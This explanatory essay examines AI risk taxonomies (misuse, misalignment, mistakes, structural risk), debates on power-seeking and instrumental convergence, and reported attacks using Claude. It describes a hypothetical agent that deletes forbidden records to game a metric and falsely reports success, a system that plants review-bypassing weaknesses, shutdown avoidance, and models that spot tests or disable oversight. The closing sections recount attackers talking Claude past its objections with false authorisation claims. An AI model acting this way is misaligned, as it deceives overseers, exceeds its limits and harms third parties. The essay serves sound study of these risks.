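# Does the danger of AI lie in its goals or in how it is used? Misuse, misalignment, and the work of security and quality control

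## What is the difference between misuse, misalignment and a mistake?

Misuse, misalignment and mistakes are three ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against its developer's wishes or the law. Misalignment is when the system pursues something its developers and users did not intend, or uses means they would reject. A mistake is harm that neither a person nor the system intended, as when a technician enters a wrong setting or the system acts on a false belief. Many writers add structural risk, which is harm that arises from competition or incentives among many actors, with no single one at fault.

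People who worry about powerful AI disagree about which of these deserves the most attention. Some expect the worst harm to come from criminals, governments or lone attackers using a capable tool. Others expect it to come from systems that can act for long periods without close supervision and whose behaviour tends towards ends that nobody chose. The disagreement matters in practice because protecting a model from theft does not stop it from misbehaving when its rightful owner uses it.

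### Training, agents and goals

Most of these systems are built on a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for computing an output from an input. At the start of training, the weights produce gibberish. The developer's software feeds in some text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In a later stage, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model uses to answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

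The model receives standing instructions from the business that deploys it and a request from the user, both as text, and computes a reply piece by piece. An agent is the same model run in a loop with tools. Software carries out the commands in the model's output, for example in a browser or on a command line, and feeds the results back to the model as more text until the task ends. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a single human instruction, and an error that would produce a bad sentence in a chatbot's reply can delete a file when an agent makes it.

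A goal, in the sense used here, is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, and a system can have one without having a mind. One test is to put obstacles in the way and see whether the system gets around them. A chess program that keeps finding new routes to checkmate as its opponent closes the old ones has checkmate as a goal, whether or not it experiences anything. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even the most extreme catastrophes would require neither consciousness nor hostility in the machine.

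A system can acquire a goal that its makers did not want, even though they control the training. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) trace such goals to two sources in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research plan from Google DeepMind. In specification gaming, the training rewards the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the training is compatible with several goals, and the model learns one that departs from the intended goal in new situations. They imagine a system that writes software and is rewarded for each change that goes live after human review. "Write good code" and "get changes accepted" earn much the same reward while the reviewers are attentive. Then the developers, pleased with the results, grant the system more permissions and review it less. A system with the goal of getting changes accepted now has a reason to slip in a weakness that lets later changes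 through without review, while one with the goal of writing good code does not. A much milder example with the same origin is that models often agree with an opinion the user has just voiced, probably in part because human raters gave better marks to answers that matched their own views.

The border between misalignment and a mistake depends on what the system "knew", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They ask whether the reason for the harm was intrinsic, meaning that it lay in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict that reason, even if it could not put it into words. A researcher might find such a reason by training a probe, a small model that takes the larger model's internal activations as its input. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. If an assistant jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the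 joke is a mistake. The test is useful, but it makes misalignment a very broad class that includes, for example, a lending system with a learned bias against minority applicants, although that bias looks much like an ordinary defect.

### One hospital, four causes

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its patient database, and one morning the records are gone. The log shows that the agent issued a delete command. This could have happened in at least four ways.

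An attacker may have stolen an administrator's password, logged in and told the agent to delete everything. In that case the agent followed its instructions, and the deletion is misuse.

In another version of the case, there was no attacker. The hospital asked the agent to bring the database's error count to zero before an audit, and the standing instructions forbade it to delete patient records. Repairing the faulty entries one by one was slow, so the agent deleted the tables that contained them, which brought the count to zero, and reported success. It had both the prohibition and accurate information about what the tables held. This is misalignment, and a small-scale case of specification gaming.

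In a third version of events, the hospital wanted the agent to empty a test copy of the database, but a technician had pasted the live database's address into the settings. The loss was a mistake because the agent carried out a sensible order on the wrong database.

Finally, imagine several suppliers competing to run the databases of every hospital in the region. Each knows that a proper trial on copied data takes months and that the first to deliver will win the contracts, so they all skip the trial. The winner's agent then wipes the records because of a fault that a trial would have exposed.

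The delete command looks the same in every case, so an investigator has to ask what would have prevented the loss. The records would have survived if there had been no attacker in the misuse case, or if the address had been right in the case of the technician's slip. More information would not have helped in the case of the forbidden shortcut, because the agent had the facts and deleted the tables anyway. In the case of the competing suppliers, replacing the winner with a more careful firm would have changed little, because that firm would have delivered late and lost the contract to another that had skipped its tests. The final step in that case was also an ordinary fault, and the race between suppliers explains why nobody had caught it. Structural risk describes what led to the final step, so an incident can belong to that class and another at once.

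### How the main classifications divide the field

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued for looking at earlier causes of harm. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, which the paper said directs attention to the end of the causal chain, where a person abuses the technology or a system behaves unexpectedly. Its main example is the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their scheme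 doesn't divide accidents any further, so the wrong database address and the forbidden shortcut both fall into that category. This mattered little when the typical accident was a car misreading the road.

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into four areas according to who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. A mistake has no adversary, and harm arises because the world is complicated. Structural risks come from incentives and culture. Shah and colleagues group risks this way because those in each area call for similar countermeasures, and they state that the areas do not cover everything and can overlap. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its weights out of the laboratory. They work only on misuse and misalignment. They set structural risks aside as mostly beyond a developer's reach, and mistakes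 because they judge severe harm from them much less likely, with possible exceptions in military use and in research that accidentally discovers a dangerous technology. Their definition of misuse requires that the user act against the developer's intent, so it excludes a developer or government that builds a system to do harm. Adding "or against the law" would cover some of these cases, but not a state that writes its own laws.

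A coarser scheme, from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has the widest official backing. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Unreliable output and loss of human control both count as malfunctions, so the distinction that Shah and colleagues care about most appears only as a division between chapters. The chapters on systemic risks cover labour markets and human autonomy, and no risk chapter is devoted to a race between suppliers. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered.

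*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, treats misuse, misalignment and systemic risk as causes, and accidents and competitive races as "amplifiers" that make every kind of harm more likely and more severe. Grey and Segerie expect most real cases to combine causes, and the causes become harder to tell apart as agents make more decisions for themselves.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), records separate facts about each risk instead of assigning it to a named class. These include whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Harm that is an expected outcome counts as "intentional", so this term doesn't require a mind either. The hospital cases can be classified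 roughly as follows.

| Classification | Attacker's order | Forbidden shortcut | Wrong database | Skipped trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | misuse | accident | accident | structure |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse | misalignment | mistake | structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | malicious use | malfunction | malfunction | malfunction |
| Grey and Segerie | misuse | misalignment | accident, as amplifier | race, as amplifier |
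| Slattery and colleagues | human, intentional, after deployment | AI, intentional, after deployment | human, unintentional, after deployment | human, unintentional, both phases |

The March 2026 version of the repository holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Slattery and colleagues attribute 42 per cent of the risks they could code to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. The other 21 per cent arise from the interaction of the two or have no clear cause (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional causes each account for 35 per cent. About 62 per cent of the risks occur after deployment and 13 per cent before it, while the other 25 per cent span both phases or have no stated time.

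These shares count the risks that frameworks list, without weighting them by likelihood or severity. A far-fetched risk counts as much as a daily one, so the shares don't show where the danger lies. Reported incidents follow a different pattern. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, about half of the incidents in a public database had an intentional cause and only 2 per cent arose before deployment. The initiative's *incident timeline* shows the intentional share, and the share due to humans, rising every year from 2021 to 2025. These figures also have weaknesses. Reporting is voluntary, a language model classifies the incidents, and a deepfake fraud with an angry victim is much more likely to reach a public database than an agent's odd behaviour inside a company.

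### Opponents and faults

It is useful to keep the classes apart because a remedy for one can be useless against another. The hospital can answer the stolen password with stricter logins and a rule that no single account may order a mass deletion. To prevent the technician's slip, it needs a trial run, a backup, and what Shah and colleagues call a shield, a separate check that every action must pass before it takes effect. Preventing the forbidden shortcut requires training that rewards a low error count only when the agent achieves it by permitted means, and tight limits on the agent's permissions in case the training fails. No single hospital or supplier can do much about the race, so addressing it requires a testing rule or a liability law that binds all the suppliers.

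A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what people want is also more useful to people who want something terrible. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, and they look to good governance, among other things, to contain it.

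Two older disciplines supply most of these remedies. Security protects against opponents who adapt, through measures such as theft protection, access limits, user vetting and attack detection. Quality control addresses faults in making and operating a product, through a specification, tests against it, control of later changes, and correction. Success in one does not guarantee success in the other. For example, an agent that reliably executes every command that passes its authorisation checks will also execute one sent from a stolen account. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety, treats reliability as related to safety but distinct from it.

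A clean test result is less reassuring when someone may be trying to make the system fail. Suppose an agent fails at random in one run out of a thousand. The chance that 3,000 independent test runs all miss the fault is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent, so after a clean result testers can fairly say that the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. But if the failure depends on one unusual wording, an attacker who discovers it can make the agent fail as often as they like, even though the tests correctly measured the risk from chance.

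Misalignment starts as a manufacturing defect, which is quality control's job, but a misaligned model may end up behaving like an opponent. Shah and colleagues plan for that possibility by borrowing from computer security. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who has legitimate access but may be disloyal, and they restrict and monitor it. The calculation about the 3,000 runs also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in service. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model does this, more clean test runs may provide very little extra assurance.

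## Does the danger lie in people's intentions or in the system's goals?

In 1960, researchers were already arguing about whether a machine could act against its owners without a hostile person directing it. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, thought it could. Arthur Samuel, who had written a well-known checkers program at IBM, thought that believing this amounted to believing in magic. Both men published their arguments in the journal *Science*, and most later arguments extend one of their positions.

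### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, drew on the checkers programs of the day. The simplest kind scored each possible move, with fixed weights for things like pieces gained and mobility, and played the move with the highest score. A learning program also went back over the record of past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener wrote, it could play markedly better than the person who had programmed it. His argument has four steps:

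1. A machine that learns develops strategies that its makers did not foresee and may need a long time to understand.
2. It acts faster than people do, so they may not find out in time that they ought to stop it.
3. It pursues the purpose that people gave it, which may be only a rough copy of the purpose they had in mind.
4. So it can do great harm that nobody intended before anyone can step in.

His examples involve no malice. A bottle factory programmed to maximise production could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned to conduct a push-button war would have to practise on war games, because learning from real wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's aims, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

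Samuel's reply appeared that September. In the parts of it that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, he reasoned as follows:

1. A machine has no will, and it does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Any intention it appears to have is the programmer's, or a subsidiary intention that follows from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified.
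3. So, rare malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in.

Samuel had a point about where a machine's purpose comes from, but he allowed for "subsidiary" intentions, which leave most of Wiener's worry in place. In the bottle factory, the owner sets the purpose and making more bottles follows strictly from it, but the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's reply also assumes that the programmer specified the rules. That was only partly true of a checkers program that learned, because its programmer wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights but the games determined their values. It is much less true of a language model, whose developers write a training procedure but no rules for answering.

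Samuel didn't change his mind. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later writing an almost paranoid obsession and complained that people who followed it blamed the computer for human failings. He preferred a 1952 essay in which Wiener attributed the danger to human stupidity and denied that machines had an independent will. Wiener had not really abandoned that view, though. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness" on the part of people who don't realise what machines can and cannot do.

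Both men blamed people, but they disagreed about whether a machine can cause harm that nobody intends. Wiener's factory owner is at fault for a careless instruction, yet nobody wanted the outcome, so his loss is a case of misalignment rather than misuse.

### AI as a tool

Samuel's position survives in the claim that AI is a tool. Its defenders now usually add an account of why people are dangerous and machines are not:

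1. The urges to dominate and to survive come from natural selection. They do not come with intelligence as such.
2. People design AI systems, and they have good reasons to make them obedient and hardly any to make them domineering.
3. A system without such urges has no motive to harm anyone.
4. So if AI causes a catastrophe, the motive behind it will be a person's.

One defender is Yann LeCun, a leading machine learning researcher. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from hundreds of podcast interviews, including one with him. According to its reconstruction, LeCun holds that evolution hardwired the desire to dominate into social species, whereas engineers have incentives to make AI submissive and can build in explicit guardrails such as "obey humans". But he says this of systems that plan towards stated objectives,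 and he thinks nobody can control language models in that way. By his account, then, the reassurance does not cover most of today's agents, which run on language models.

The usual reply is that developers train these systems more than they design them. Training can favour domineering behaviour if it scores well, even when nobody wants it.

A system can also have a reason to stay in operation without any built-in fear of death. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A capable robot with this goal has a reason to avoid being switched off on the way, because "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Avoiding shutdown is one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions, and here it follows from an innocent instruction.

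The soundest part of the tool argument is probably its claim that intelligence doesn't bring any particular motive with it, such as a lust for power. People who fear AI's goals start from the same observation, since it implies that intelligence doesn't bring kindness either.

### Gradual progress and countermeasures

LeCun also expects that people will have time to correct their mistakes. The wording of the premises that Koçak and colleagues give him is the language models' paraphrase and not his own, but in outline they are these:

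1. Capability will grow in small steps, with systems as clever as a cat well before systems cleverer than people.
2. At each step developers can add protections, much as engineers refined the turbojet over decades and made it safer by making it better.
3. Breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so many actors will have comparable systems and can turn good ones against rogue ones.
4. Throughout history, countermeasures have followed new technology.
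5. So the risk of catastrophe is manageable.

The argument applies to misuse as well as misalignment. For instance, LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant that blocks AI-written propaganda the way a spam filter blocks junk mail.

Koçak and colleagues compare this with the argument of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. He likens the task to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that the software would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while it modified itself and dealt with hostile people, and that a failure on this scale would leave no second chance. They found that the two men disagree on three separate points, namely whether capability will grow slowly enough for protections to keep up, whether good systems could undo what rogue ones had done, and whether the history of countermeasures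 is any guide to irreversible disasters. Four further disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed about how fast capability will grow.

The turbojet is a fair precedent only for failures that engineers can survive and study. On the other hand, Yampolskiy sets a very high standard by asking for a guarantee of permanent safety. No engineer can guarantee that a dam will stand forever, yet a country may still sensibly build one. Similarly, the risk from AI could be manageable even if nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

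A more awkward problem for gradualism is that small steps help only if the faults show up while the steps are still small. In the code-writing system that Shah and colleagues imagined, the fault would appear only after the reviewers had relaxed, and slow progress might even encourage them to relax.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for confidence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) places the main defences against misuse outside the model:

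1. Whether a piece of AI output is harmful depends on its use. The same persuasive email can be an advertisement or the bait in a fraud.
2. The model usually lacks that information when it writes the email.
3. The people who run email filters and web browsers can see more of the context, and they can use AI too.
4. So the main defences belong downstream, near the point where the harm would occur.

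This argument is convincing for fraud, which is frequent, mostly recoverable, and has to get past filters that somebody controls. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, which doesn't have to pass any such filter and can spread for months before there is a vaccine. A filter on incoming messages also wouldn't have stopped the hospital's own agent from deleting patient records to lower the error count. For systems that misbehave on their own, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on firms to withhold important tasks until a system has worked reliably on lesser ones, but firms may not do so when a rival offers to skip the trial.

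### Power as a means to almost any end

The case for locating the danger in the system's goals runs like this:

1. A system can be highly capable and have almost any final goal.
2. Whatever the final goal, power, resources and continued operation will usually help the system achieve it.
3. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, so it can instil a goal that nobody chose.
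4. A sufficiently capable system with such a goal will act on the advantage that power gives it.
5. So it may take power from people although no person asked it to.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Koçak and colleagues found four of the podcast guests who deny this, arguing that a truly intelligent system would weigh many considerations and reason its way to human values. One guest finds it contradictory to imagine a machine brilliant enough to cure cancer and too stupid to see that the cure must not kill everyone. But a system may represent what people want accurately and still pursue something else, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. The thesis is weak in that it covers only what is possible and doesn't help predict which goals training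 is likely to produce.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that power is useful for most ends. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom did so in 2012. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It cooperates with people as long as that yields the most decimals, and turns on them once it expects to get more by destroying them.

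Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a formal version in 2021. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarises their proof as showing that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to lead to states with more power. Power here means roughly the ability to reach valuable states later. For example, suppose a system must end up in one of four rooms, and the left door leads to one of them while the right door leads to the other three. If the rooms' rewards are independent random draws from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind the right door with probability 3/4. Shutdown is like the left door because it leaves nothing further to choose. The proof assumes that the system acts optimally on a randomly drawn reward, but the goals that training produces are far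 from random.

Training quite often goes wrong in small ways. Thorstad (2026) collects examples in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, although he is sceptical of the larger argument. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another learned to open chests with keys and came to treat the keys as valuable in themselves. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

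Such habits may be hard to correct even after someone has spotted them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes this difficulty in the case of power-seeking. If developers penalise the attempts they can see but still reward the results that power brings, they may end up rewarding a system for seeking power discreetly.

### Would a system act on the advantage?

Most philosophical criticism concerns the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will take it". Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

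1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many agents will pursue power.
3. Many agents will pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the claim about permanent disempowerment supports a forecast of catastrophe, and most of the arguments show little more than that power is useful. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A system may likewise have several goals that limit each other. Misalignment alone does not make a system dangerous either. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would hurt nobody. A dangerous system would have to put far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or value something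 else so highly that the disempowerment hardly counted.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. He argues that the standard horror stories assume developers must give the system a crude formula. In Russell's story, a system that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. When Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, by then an old model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

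That experiment is weak evidence. It shows that the model can give the right answer in conversation, but the worry is about what an agent does several hundred steps into a task with a reward at the end. A system with a hidden goal would also give the reassuring answer, and Thorstad himself notes that a system aiming to disempower humanity would be unlikely to reveal it. His point about scale is better. A bucket on the head is far from world domination, and anyone who predicts world domination needs to explain how the fault grows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to more recent models that tried to disable oversight, though the evidence rests partly on the models' written reasoning, which may not match their internal computations.

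Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, attacks the earlier claim that extreme power is useful at all. He restates Bostrom's argument in three lines:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something exactly when doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal.
3. So an agent with almost any goal has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

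The answer depends on what "promotes" means. Sharadin concludes that promotion always involves a comparison between two particular actions. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G exactly when success is more probable given A than given B, or Pr(G | A) > Pr(G | B). A more natural definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would otherwise be, but "otherwise" is hard to define. If it means doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal. Yet it can, as when a job applicant is certain to get the post unless he pesters the committee.

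The claim about extreme resources looks much weaker once the comparison is explicit. Suppose a system's goal is to calculate a million decimals of pi by Friday, and renting an ordinary computer gives it a 99 per cent chance of success. Seizing every data centre on Earth would give it more hardware but also start a fight, which might lower its chance to 90 per cent. Seizing the data centres therefore promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with renting the computer. Sharadin holds that acquiring extreme resources is not, in general, better than acquiring moderate ones, so there is no general reason to do it.

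Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give three replies to Sharadin, all concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a future AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive ability. First, they argue that such a system would be so far ahead of its opponents that taking over would be easy, so the drawback that decides Sharadin's comparison would be small. Second, they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals, which have no limit in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight". Third, they argue that a second-best means can still be worth pursuing. Water may matter most for staying alive, but people who drink it also look after their health in other ways. Similarly, a fast enough system could work on its goal directly and gather power at the same time.

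The point about open-ended goals seems to me the strongest of the three in the abstract, and the pi example brings it out.

An ordinary computer is enough to calculate a million decimals, but no amount of hardware is enough if the goal is to calculate as many as possible, so the difference between moderate and extreme acquisition returns. The danger therefore depends a good deal on which sort of goal developers build or training instils, and the theory of convergence can't settle that. The claim that takeover would be easy assumes a system that is already far more capable than everyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a similar conclusion. He finds some truth in the convergence thesis but thinks it may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals one can't always say which of its options gives it more power.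 It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

Another objection is that trained systems may have no overall goal. Much training teaches a system which actions are rewarded in which situations, and the result may be a set of habits, each triggered by its context. Human snap judgements work somewhat like this. Such a system might never pursue power outside the situations where a particular habit applies.

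Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the training method does not determine what the finished network computes. Planning is a flexible way to solve many tasks, so a network may learn to plan internally even if nobody built a planner into it, and a network that plans can work out that power is useful. Even a system that could not plan might seek power out of habit, since training selects useful habits. They concede that systems that run on habits or have closed-ended goals may be less prone to extreme behaviour than the classic argument suggests, although nobody has confirmed this in complex environments.

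*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its own goals, which is another item on the usual list of convergent aims. One way to see this is that once an agent gives up a goal, it no longer has the goal that giving it up would frustrate. If they are right, a rational system need not resist when developers retrain it. Money, computers and allies would still be useful to it.

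Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also offer a fallback argument that doesn't rely on convergence. If superintelligent aliens able to enslave or destroy humanity were about to arrive, and every theory about their intentions was worthless, few people would feel safe. Humans need very specific conditions to flourish, and most goals a powerful system might have don't include maintaining those conditions. The argument is a sound reason for caution about building such a system, but it is weak as a forecast, because developers don't pick goals blindly from everything possible, and they train their systems largely on human writing.

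### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues wanted to know where such arguments diverge. They studied the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series whose guests include many AI researchers and executives, using episodes 1 to 493 (April 2018 to March 2026) except for two that were unavailable. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, independently summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and then broke the reasoning into conclusions and premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their work and made the final decision. The premises, including those the guest had left unstated, were sorted into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

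The corpus yielded 209 conclusions about existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, producing 9,182 pairs. The models classified the two conclusions as inconsistent in 82 per cent of pairs. For those pairs, the researchers looked for clashing premises, and counted a clash as a root unless settling another clash would resolve it.

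| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causal claims and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the roots, far more than their share of the premises. Definitions account for only a small share. The two sides disagree about how AI systems work and what will happen next, but they mostly accept the same facts and both regard extinction as terrible. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months came to much the same conclusion and changed hardly anyone's mind.

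Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by causal mechanism. Eight speakers argued that the risk is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency. The most common pessimistic argument, made by twelve speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. Koçak and colleagues classed the misuse argument as optimistic about existential risk, which can mislead, because the eight speakers who made it do think that people may use AI to do harm on a civilisational scale. On the pessimistic side, seven speakers warn that whoever controls AI could impose a lasting dictatorship, and three fear that AI will empower people who want to cause as much harm as possible. Both camps are thus concerned about misuse, but they disagree about whether this concern replaces the concern about autonomous systems or adds to it.

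These numbers come from one podcast whose host chooses the guests, so the split of eight against twelve doesn't measure expert opinion. The coding also depends on language models at every stage. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries of the interviews and did not check the later stage, where the models classified the disagreements. Values may also be under-counted, since speakers often leave them unsaid and the models have to guess. The finding that the dispute is mainly about causes and forecasts looks fairly robust because it agrees with the earlier project, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

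Surveys reach more people, but their questions are blunter. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those who rated a list of scenarios, 73 per cent thought each of two kinds of misuse deserved substantial or extreme concern: dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations. A catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly set goals was also on the list, but it was not among the five scenarios that drew the most concern.

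Answers to other questions in the same survey suggest the opposite. Respondents asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median of 5 per cent. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from a human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second estimate should not have been higher than the first. The researchers' estimates evidently depended a good deal on which danger the question mentioned.

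## What harm have people done with AI so far?

Most of the record of how people had misused AI by late 2026 comes from AI developers, who can inspect their customers' conversations with a model, and from security firms that investigate break-ins. Computer crime and espionage make up the largest part of this record.

Each case raises three questions: what the person wanted, what the AI contributed, and what the person could have done without it. The last two are easy to confuse. An AI agent can carry out most of an attack and still make little difference to the result, if the attackers had the skill and staff to do the work themselves. Researchers call the difference that the AI makes "uplift".

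### A spying campaign run through Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, noticed that customers were using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. That November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

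The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, inside their own software. A person entered a target, and the software split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave each job to a separate copy of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work on its own. The attackers also claimed to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. People stepped in to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, authorise the use of stolen passwords, and decide which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

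Anthropic estimated from the pattern of activity that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Several requests arrived per second, and far more data went into the model than text came out, which suggests that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. The inference that software was running most of the attack looks sound, but the percentage is less certain because Anthropic did not define a unit of tactical work. In the example above, the human share would be somewhere between 1 and 14 per cent if measured by time, but far higher if measured by the most important decisions.

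Outside critics also complained that they could not check Anthropic's report. Security firms usually publish network addresses, file fingerprints and log extracts from an attack so that others can look for the same intruder. Anthropic published none of these for GTG-1002, and in the same report it recommended AI for cyber defence, a market it sells to.

Even if the 80 to 90 per cent figure is right, it measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much it added to what the group could do. The group was state-sponsored and could presumably have used human hackers to seek the same intelligence. It relied mostly on open-source tools that anyone can download. The AI added labour, which allowed a few people to attack many targets at once. It also created some extra work, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that did not work. A handful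 of successes from about 30 targets is not obviously better than a skilled team without AI would have achieved, though that team would have needed more people.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

A larger theft ran from December 2025 to mid-February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated it and published its findings on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April. According to Live Science's summary of the findings, the attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, and took 195 million identity and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has only about 130 million inhabitants, so the 195 million must be a count of records, not of living people.

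Gambit's researchers were searching the internet for traces of hackers at work when they found a long series of the attacker's conversations with Claude in public view, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Press coverage of the conversations, quoted in the security writer Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, reported that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then complied and executed thousands of commands on government networks. SC Media reported that the attacker had presented the work as a bug hunt, in which outsiders look for an organisation's security flaws with its permission, and that Claude identified 20 flaws for the attacker to use. Claude objected again when the attacker wanted to delete logs, which an honest tester would have little reason to do, but the attacker persuaded it by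 claiming to do authorised research.

Mexico's tax authority and its electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach. In *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless lists it as harm that has occurred, although an AI system wrote the explanation for that entry. Gambit stood to gain from a sensational finding, since it released the research alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. But Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, so somebody had very probably used Claude in this way. Gambit's own account is the main evidence for the number of stolen records.

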